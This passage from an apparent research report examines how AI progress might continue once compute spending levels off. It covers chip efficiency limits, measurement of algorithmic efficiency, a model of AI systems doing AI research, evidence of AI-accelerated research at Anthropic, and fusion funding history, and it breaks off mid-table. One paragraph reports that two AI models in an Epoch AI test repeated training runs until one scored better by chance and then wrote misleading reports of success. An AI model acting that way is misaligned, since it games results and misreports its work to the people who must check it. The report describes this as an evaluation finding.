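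The number of operations that graphics chips perform per unit of energy has grown about 1.29× a year, doubling roughly every 2.7 years. Performance per dollar of hardware has grown faster, so electricity makes up a growing part of the total cost. If both trends continue and the price of power stays the same, electricity would cost as much as the hardware after about 16 years. Growth in performance per dollar, counting both hardware and electricity, would then gradually approach 1.29× a year.

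Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient chips could become with CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They calculated the energy for one operation as

E = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which also charges one wire. Q is the heat a transistor releases each time it switches, C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L is the wire's length and V is the voltage. Q has a physical minimum because erasing a bit always releases some heat, and storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum. Wires may be harder to improve. Their capacitance per unit of length has barely changed since 2007, although shorter wires and lower voltages would help.

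The researchers chose a plausible range for each quantity and combined thousands of random draws from those ranges. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100 at the same precision, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 14 to 27 years. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit precision could improve efficiency by a further factor of up to 16.

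The estimate does not cover technologies that would replace CMOS, such as reversible computing, which recovers much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. In 2020, Borkar thought the industry would need such a replacement within ten to twenty years. Tom Conte of the Georgia Institute of Technology expected a new approach might take another decade just to leave the laboratory. Physical limits could therefore slow progress in the late 2030s or 2040s, but probably not in the next few years.

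### Whether the AI boom speeds up chip research

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected unusually fast gains around 2030, because companies are spending more on research into AI chips and because Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear, which would cut the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30–60%.

Performance per dollar was not clearly improving faster by 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that it rose about 13-fold between the P100 in 2016 and the H100 in late 2022, and another 2.9-fold by the GB300 in mid-2025, which is about 1.5× a year in both periods. But new chips take years to design, so most of the research funded by the boom had not yet reached the market.

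In the model based on Bloom and colleagues, if the number of researchers doubled at once and then stayed constant, growth in price-performance would jump from 1.4× to almost 2× a year. It would fall back to 1.4× after about eight years and keep declining. In practice the gain would be smaller and slower to arrive, because new researchers need training and some would duplicate each other's work. Still, chips could keep improving at their usual rate for several years after a boom in AI spending leveled off.

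If Nvidia's margins fell, buyers would get cheaper chips, but Nvidia would have less money for research. The saving would also come only once, so it would raise the growth rate for only a few years.

Another commenter argued that chip production would keep expanding even after investment slowed. Their central guess was that the area of silicon produced would grow 1.3× a year and performance per unit of area 1.2×, or 1.56× combined. With flat spending, buyers could only afford the extra silicon if its price per unit of area fell 23% a year. A reply pointed out that wafers are becoming more complicated to make, so their cost per unit of area probably will not fall. Cheaper computation would then have to come from getting more performance out of each square millimetre, and chip makers have needed a growing number of researchers to do that.

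## Algorithmic efficiency

If computing budgets stop growing, further progress will depend largely on better methods. Researchers discovered most past methods while compute was growing several-fold a year, and some of them produced larger gains when developers used more compute. It is therefore unclear how fast efficiency would improve without that growth.

### How researchers measure efficiency

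The simplest way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to track how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same amount of training compute but scored far lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores of other GPT models indicate roughly how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, which implies that efficiency improved 2–5× a year.

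Researchers can also fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a capability score that combines many benchmarks, F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta had used the same methods at several sizes within each family. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

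Epoch AI's best guess of about 10× a year (2× to 50×) comes from its 2026 review of such studies. The estimate also includes gains from post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. The studies mostly miss those gains because developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes.

### Why the estimates differ

Because k is in an exponent, small changes in it have large effects on the estimate of efficiency growth. The estimate is 4× a year with the value from the Llama 2 models and 20× with the lower value from Llama 3.1. A lower k implies that compute helps less and that methods account for more of the improvement.

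Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the level of capability chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) measured how quickly the compute needed to classify images at a given accuracy fell by half. For 60% accuracy, this took 7.7 months, equivalent to a 2.9× efficiency gain per year. For 88%, close to the best result at the time, it took 0.67 months, or about 250,000× per year. Few models had reached the higher level, so small differences between them had a large effect on the estimate. In a similar example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from these two models would imply a 240-million-fold efficiency gain per year.

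Statistical models avoid some of this noise but depend on questionable assumptions. One of Epoch AI's own studies, which estimated 3× a year, assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If developers with less data tend to have better methods, the model underestimates the value of large datasets and overestimates how much methods improve over time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) estimates that this could overstate the logarithmic growth rate by about a factor of nine, which would reduce 3× a year to 1.13×.

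### Testing one improvement at a time

The same Epoch AI study found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments in which they removed one improvement from a modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They used a very small model, with 3.6 million parameters.

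| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the formula that transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer way of representing word order | 1.44× |
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.87× |
| Newer schedule for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05× |

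These gains do not multiply. When the researchers reversed four improvements at once, they measured a loss of 1.33×, compared with the 3.43× implied by reversing each one separately. The parts of a modern model work well together, so an old part can do more damage there than in the design it came from.

At this scale, a modern model was 6.28 times as efficient as one with the main design used before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied this by gains from other research: about 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The result was about 60×, which left a gap of more than 350× to explain.

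### Gains that grow with compute

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design than the Transformer, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, can draw directly on every earlier token in the passage.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. To reach a loss that takes a Transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute. To reach a lower loss, which according to Epoch AI takes a Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly quadrupled while compute rose about 30-fold. If that pattern continues, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6.

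A scale-dependent innovation is a change of method whose benefit grows with training compute. The paper's second example is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks, based on small experiments that left some parameters out of the count. The Chinchilla researchers corrected this recommendation in 2022 by showing that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network. The older rule caused little harm at the scales OpenAI had tested, but it left larger models increasingly short of text. By the paper's calculation, switching to the Chinchilla rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at the 2023 frontier and nearly 10 times as efficient at the 2025 frontier.

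The paper estimates a total efficiency gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes 846×, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10×, and everything else about 2.5×. The first two, both scale-dependent, account for 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a new design needs a tenth as much compute as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and a hundredth as much at 10²⁴. Developers adopt it and then change only the scale of their models. If compute grows 5× a year, they get from the first scale to the second in 5.7 years. A researcher who compares each year's largest model with the old design will find that efficiency grew about 1.5× a year, even though nobody improved the methods after the first year. If compute had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the researcher would have found no further progress.

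The measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the design used for comparison. In the paper's projections, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary Transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the earlier paper's results to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, or 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×. The earlier paper gives a gain of only about 20× at that scale, but this is hard to reconcile with its measured gain of 26× for the Transformer at a smaller scale, so 155× seems more plausible.

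Even 1.9× a year is a generous estimate of future progress, because most of the 155× gain came from a single invention in 2017. Without the two scale-dependent innovations, the gain is 2.5×, or 1.12× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than 10×, or at most about 1.3–1.4× a year, including several tricks that the 155× estimate left out.

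### Extrapolating from small models

The largest Transformers in these experiments took about 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and the LSTMs took less than 10¹⁷. The 2025 estimate is for a training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it extrapolates over more than five orders of magnitude. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, but the paper follows the trend among notable models in general.

A small error in the slopes becomes a large one over such a distance. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. A revised version of the paper puts the Transformer's advantage at 7.9× to 29× in the experiments. It also reduces the estimated total gain by 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, with a range of 485× to 35,860× depending on the assumptions.

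Scale dependence could also be stronger than the paper suggests. The paper treats mixtures of experts as a constant 2× efficiency gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of about 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain kept growing with compute.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion using a much larger model, though at about 165 million parameters it was still small by commercial standards. Three improvements that work at any scale made the model 3.5 times as efficient, while published estimates of the Transformer's efficiency gain at large scale were 10–50× or more. Josephson also describes multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that brought little benefit to small models when researchers introduced it in 2019 but became important once models were large enough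 to run short of memory.

Neither set of experiments measured the effect of better data or post-training. Forethought thinks the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning probably also depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. But no one has measured how that gain changes with compute.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress has come from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2, but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen 3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge put the revenue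 of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

Millidge offered no measurements but proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data made more difference. In 2026, *pretraining progress is mostly data* reported such an experiment. The researchers combined model designs from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2, with public datasets from the same years. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times.

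Multiplying the two gains would give 44×. But when the researchers compared the 2019 design and data with those from 2025, efficiency had grown only 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold in six years. In the ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggested.

The balance may be different for large models. A small model can retain only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model can learn from a wider range of text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful. Newer designs also make it possible to train very large models without the process breaking down, a benefit that an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure.

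Data gains may continue when training compute levels off, since a developer can improve a dataset without training a larger model. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason that capabilities improved in the year before its review, when training compute grew little. However, most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages. Better selection from a fixed collection can improve a dataset only so much, so this part of the gain is one-time. Gains from expert-written and synthetic data could last longer, but the experiment did not include those kinds of data.

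Progress at a fixed level of performance can also be measured against GPT-2. A small open model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough split of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software that uses the hardware more efficiently, and 8× from data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits algorithms with a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5× a year.

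These estimates and the experiment on designs and datasets suggest that efficiency at small scales has improved 1.6× to 2.5× a year since 2019. If this continued after spending levelled off, and price-performance grew 1.4× a year, effective compute would grow 2.2× to 3.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly a third to a half of the 10.5× pace in the example at the start of the report. But researchers made these improvements while the compute available for experiments was growing quickly, so a plateau in spending could slow them too.

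### The law of idea production

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. E is experiment compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas. The constant c only sets the units.

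The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when experiment compute increases. If λ is 0.5, researchers need four times as much experiment compute to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant amount of experiment compute raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

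Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = c × E^λ / A^β

For this rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. On a logarithmic scale, E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

where g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute. Efficiency moves towards this rate by itself. If A grows faster, A^β outpaces E^λ and slows it down, and if A grows more slowly, the opposite happens.

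Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate from OpenAI's history that λ/β is about 0.95. If experiment compute grows 4× a year, efficiency grows 4^0.95 ≈ 3.7× a year, close to their separate estimate of 3.5×. If experiment compute stops growing (g_E = 0), efficiency keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, and its growth rate approaches zero in the long run.

The ratio λ/β determines the long-run growth rate, but β alone determines how quickly growth fades. The next table assumes that β is 1, λ is 0.95, and experiment compute had been growing 4× a year before the change. In the middle column, the budget is flat but buys 1.4× as much computation each year.

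| Years after the change | Efficiency if experiment compute still grows 4× a year | If it grows 1.4× a year | If it stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7× | 2.6× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 52× | 7.6× | 5.0× |
| 5 | 720× | 17× | 7.6× |
| 10 | 520,000× | 98× | 14× |

If experiment compute stops growing, efficiency gains slow to about 10% a year after a decade. If the budget stays flat, they settle at about 1.4× a year, because researchers can still run more experiments as computation gets cheaper. If β were 0.5 and the ratio stayed the same, efficiency would rise 58-fold instead of 14-fold over ten years without growth in experiment compute.

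Under this law, efficiency compounds only while research resources keep growing. If β were zero or negative, progress would make further progress easy enough to sustain itself without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies suggest the same for software and AI.

The equation leaves out research staff. In an alternative version, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with a combination of experiment compute and staff, giving staff a weight of about two-thirds. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year. If that growth continued while experiment compute stayed flat, efficiency would still grow about 1.35× a year in the long run. A company with a flat budget could not keep hiring at that pace, although AI systems that do research might take the place of new staff.

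The equation also leaves out scale dependence. Some of the measured rise in A came from using existing discoveries in larger training runs, but the equation counts all of it as new discoveries. Epoch AI points out that estimates that ignore this exaggerate the returns to research. Such estimates also make the slowdown look too gradual, because gains that come only from larger runs would end as soon as training compute stopped growing.

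Without large experiments, researchers may also struggle to find scale-dependent innovations. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. If so, companies could keep testing ideas at that scale after a plateau, but would have trouble recognising a method that helps only at larger scales.

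### Expectations for a future with fixed compute

Forethought argues that scale dependence can lower or raise expectations for progress at fixed compute. It can lower them because past progress would have been much slower without growth in compute. If the future resembles the past, efficiency at fixed compute will double about every 13 months or more slowly, instead of every seven or eight months.

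The case for raising them is that future methods may differ from past ones. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, researchers at a plateau of 10²⁷ FLOP would have different options from those they had at 10¹⁸. Some of those methods might bring much larger gains, which would make them easier to find. A method that is 100 times as efficient is noticeable even in a clumsy first version, while a 20% gain can be hidden by differences in how carefully researchers tuned each model.

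Nobody knows how many methods for improving algorithmic efficiency exist at the scales developers are now reaching. But compute has been growing so fast that researchers have had little time to explore each new scale. If compute levelled off soon, they could spend years finding methods that work at that scale, and efficiency gains might slow later than the historical record suggests.

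## AI systems that do AI research

A developer with a flat budget cannot keep hiring researchers, so under the idea-production law its efficiency gains slow down. AI systems that do research could prevent this slowdown. As methods improve, each system needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them to look for further improvements. If this works well enough, efficiency could keep compounding with no increase in spending.

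### The software feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, which can then improve the algorithms further. This cycle is called the software feedback loop. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

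Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. At the threshold, r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work but there are also twice as many researchers, so the pace stays constant. The table shows three doublings for values of r above and below 1, assuming that the first takes a year.

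| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Work if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 1.5 | Work if r = 0.75 | Time if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| Second | 2 | 1.6 | 9.5 months | 2.5 | 15 months |
| Third | 4 | 2.5 | 7.6 months | 6.3 | 19 months |

Efficiency rises eightfold in 29 months if r is 1.5 and in 46 months if r is 0.75. The tenth doubling takes six weeks at the higher value and eight years at the lower one. With r at 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years, so growth would have to hit some limit that the formula leaves out.

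The example also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if the company ran enough AI researchers to do the rest instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models better technology as both increasing the amount of AI research that a given amount of compute supports and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

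### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. All are above the threshold, but they rely on limited data and simplified models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe earlier evidence from various fields as imperfect and mixed. The ratio of 0.95 from OpenAI's history, cited in the discussion of the idea-production law, is just below the threshold, but it is only loosely comparable because it measures the return on experiment compute.

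Correcting for scale-dependent innovations could also bring the higher estimates below the threshold. For language models, efficiency at a fixed level of compute seems to have grown about 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale. If the same correction applied to the three subfields, r would fall to between 0.6 and just under 1. The available estimates therefore do not show whether the loop would speed up or fade.

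### Whether experiments limit the loop

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Once they had made each experiment as informative as possible, adding more researchers might achieve very little. As ideas kept getting harder to find, each would take more experiments, and progress would slow.

How serious this problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Better thinking might replace some experiments by ruling out bad ideas in advance or by getting more information from small tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula from economics, which gives labour and compute equal weight:

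speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both relative to today. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5, research moves at 2/(1/K + 1/L) times today's speed. With the same compute, ten times as much labour would make research 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could only double its speed.

| σ | Speed with 10× labour | Speed with 1,000× labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
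|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI cited 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that, if AI research were similar, the loop would fade before making software ten times as efficient.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, so they could measure how strongly companies shifted towards compute in response. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee, so they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, a shortage of compute would not stop the loop.

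They then tried a second version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of such experiments is research compute divided by training compute. Training runs had grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests they could not easily replace these experiments with researchers. This version put σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

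The data cannot show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, and this assumption made the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first version is also uncertain, because its estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently.

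If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, unlimited acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause it. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research. If that share is half, r for labour and compute combined must exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate.

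These thresholds determine what happens in the very long run, but a σ slightly below 1 still allows a large acceleration before then. At σ = 0.89, the formula's maximum speed is more than 300 times the current speed.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought addressed the argument about near-frontier experiments before Whitfill and Wu published. Besides making Davidson's point about extrapolating from smaller tests, it notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is near zero, although it is weakened by the fact that part of the measured progress came from using older discoveries in larger training runs.

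Forethought also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the typical one. Some routes to better AI, such as scaffolding, may need few large experiments.

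For these reasons, Forethought thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and a shortage of compute would do little to slow the loop early on. But in the table, a thousand times as much labour makes research only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1, so the shortage already matters a good deal. Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

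### Faster progress at Anthropic

In 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, compute and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

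Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

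AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

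If AI assistance did double the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's result that algorithmic efficiency grew perhaps 2.5–3 times as fast as before, because growth in training compute did not speed up and algorithmic efficiency had to supply all the extra progress. She widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute are equally important and σ is 1, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so going 2–3 times as fast takes 4–9 times as much labour.

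Ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from using internal models. If these figures are roughly right, σ in the formula above must be above 0.5, because at 0.5 even unlimited labour would only double the speed of research. A lower σ would still be possible if labour had more than half the weight.

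### What AI systems contribute to research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The share it led in February was less than 1%, according to ITHome's Chinese-language report *Anthropic: Claude now leads 26% of internal AI R&D work* (2026).

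Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks, drawn from internal work records and messages, and had Claude models judge how automated each kind of task was. The estimate depends on those judgements, and it measures a share of tasks rather than a gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain in labour would have to come mostly from AI speeding up work that people still led.

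Outside tests suggest that AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at finding new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, which the models had not seen, a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU hours to develop an alternative.

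GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but only 15% after the testers accounted for its slower training. The model seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote reports that misleadingly suggested success. People would have to check such results carefully, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

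GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better by reproducing part of the published method, which was probably in its training data. It still fell short of the original result, so finding ideas was not the only difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, but the test is closer than one with a known target to what a self-sustaining loop of AI research would require.

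*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also cites findings that teams of agents did worse than their best member and that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people. If many copies of a model tend to pursue the same ideas, doubling the number of copies less than doubles the useful research effort, and the loop is weaker than the first table implies.

These results are compatible with a large speed-up in research at Anthropic, where people can choose the questions and judge the answers while Claude does much of the work in between. Anthropic also has stronger models than those tested. But as long as the hardest parts of research need people, better algorithms do not automatically provide more of everything research needs.

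### Research after compute stops growing

The acceleration at Anthropic happened while compute was growing quickly. METR found that training compute did not grow unusually fast, so compute does not explain the change in pace, but sustaining the new pace may still depend on more compute. With more chips, the company could run more experiments and more copies of Claude, and train larger models that were better at research.

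The outside tests limited compute, but they covered single projects lasting days, not years of research on a fixed budget. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell how it treated compute for experiments. Even a reliable forecast for a year of rapid compute growth would be little help in predicting progress after compute plateaus.

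A rough calculation shows how much AI researchers could matter after spending levels off. Suppose that before then, experiment compute grew 4× a year, staff 1.6× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. If compute and labour have equal weight and σ is 1, research effort grew √(4 × 1.6) ≈ 2.5× a year. For efficiency to grow 3× a year, r would be about 1.2 for the two inputs combined.

After the plateau, experiment compute grows only 1.4× a year, as chips get cheaper. If people do all the research and their number stays constant, efficiency growth eventually falls to about 1.2× a year. If AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers grows as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, and efficiency growth settles at about 2.6× a year. If hardware were completely fixed, efficiency growth would still fade, because r is below 2, the threshold that applies when labour has half the weight.

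With cheaper chips included, effective compute would grow about 3.7× a year. On a log scale, that is 55% of the pace in the original example, where spending was rising. If half of past efficiency growth depended on larger training runs, efficiency would grow only 1.3× a year even with fully automated research, and effective compute would grow at about a quarter of the original pace. A σ below 1 would slow growth further in both cases.

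## Fusion, particle accelerators and Apollo after their budgets stopped growing

Forecasts of AI progress on a flat budget depend on equations with uncertain exponents. Older technologies provide rougher evidence. Governments spent heavily on nuclear fusion, particle accelerators and the Apollo Moon landings, then stopped raising the budgets or cut them. In each case, we can identify when funding stopped growing and compare what happened before and after.

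### The triple product

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only in an extremely hot gas called a plasma. The plasma also has to be dense, and it has to keep its heat long enough for the reactions to release more energy than the heating used. Researchers combine these requirements in one figure:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

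Confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. Temperature is in kiloelectronvolts, and 1 keV is about 12 million °C. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is projected to reach a density of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, which multiply to a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹. Breakeven, where fusion power equals heating power, requires a triple product of about 10²¹ at around 20 keV.

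*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the results of dozens of experiments. The table lists some of the results for tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold plasma inside a doughnut-shaped vessel. The funding figures come from *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history of the US magnetic fusion programme.

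| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) | US fusion funding that year (2000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | $130 million |
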